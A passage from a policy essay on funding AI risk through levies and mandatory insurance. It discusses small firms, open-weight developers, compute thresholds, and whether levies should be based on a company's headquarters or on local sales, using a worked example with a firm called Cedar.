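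Small firms shouldn't get the same exemption from paying for risk. A start-up with one dangerous model can cause as much damage as a large company, and it has less money to compensate victims. It might reasonably pay nothing into the research fund and still have to buy insurance. The premium could put it out of business and reduce competition, but if the estimate of its risk is right, the public has been bearing that risk instead. Fixed thresholds also go out of date as models become more efficient. Sanders's bill usefully addresses this by having the Commerce secretary adjust its compute threshold every year.

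Developers of open models are harder to charge, because other companies can earn money from a model whose weights anyone can download. Suppose an open developer earns $1 billion from running its own model, while other companies earn $9 billion from running copies. A 0.3 percent levy on the developer would raise $3 million. Extending it to the other companies would raise another $27 million, though people who ran the model privately would still pay nothing. A charge on training compute would apply directly to the developer, even if it earned nothing.

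There is a case for asking less of open developers, since outside researchers can study their models without permission, which contributes to a public good. But once the weights are released, the developer can't withdraw them if somebody finds a dangerous flaw. A discount on the research levy for opening a model might be fair, provided it didn't reduce what the developer owed for risk.

If a national levy applied only to companies with headquarters in the country, a firm could avoid it by moving abroad. Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by treating some companies that have moved abroad as American. A country could instead tax sales to local customers, wherever the seller is based. If Cedar were foreign and made a fifth of its sales in the country imposing the levy, it would pay $6 million instead of $30 million, and other countries would have to collect the rest. A country could also make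 insurance a condition of selling there, which would be more practical than collecting billions from a bankrupt company overseas.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that policies on AI development shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries. A levy based on where a developer has its headquarters would do that if only cautious countries imposed it. A levy on local sales is fairer, because foreign and domestic firms pay the same rate on sales to the same customers. But it would collect nothing from a foreign developer that gives its weights away and sells nothing locally. The government imposing the levy could charge the local companies that host the model, but only the developer's own government could make the developer pay.
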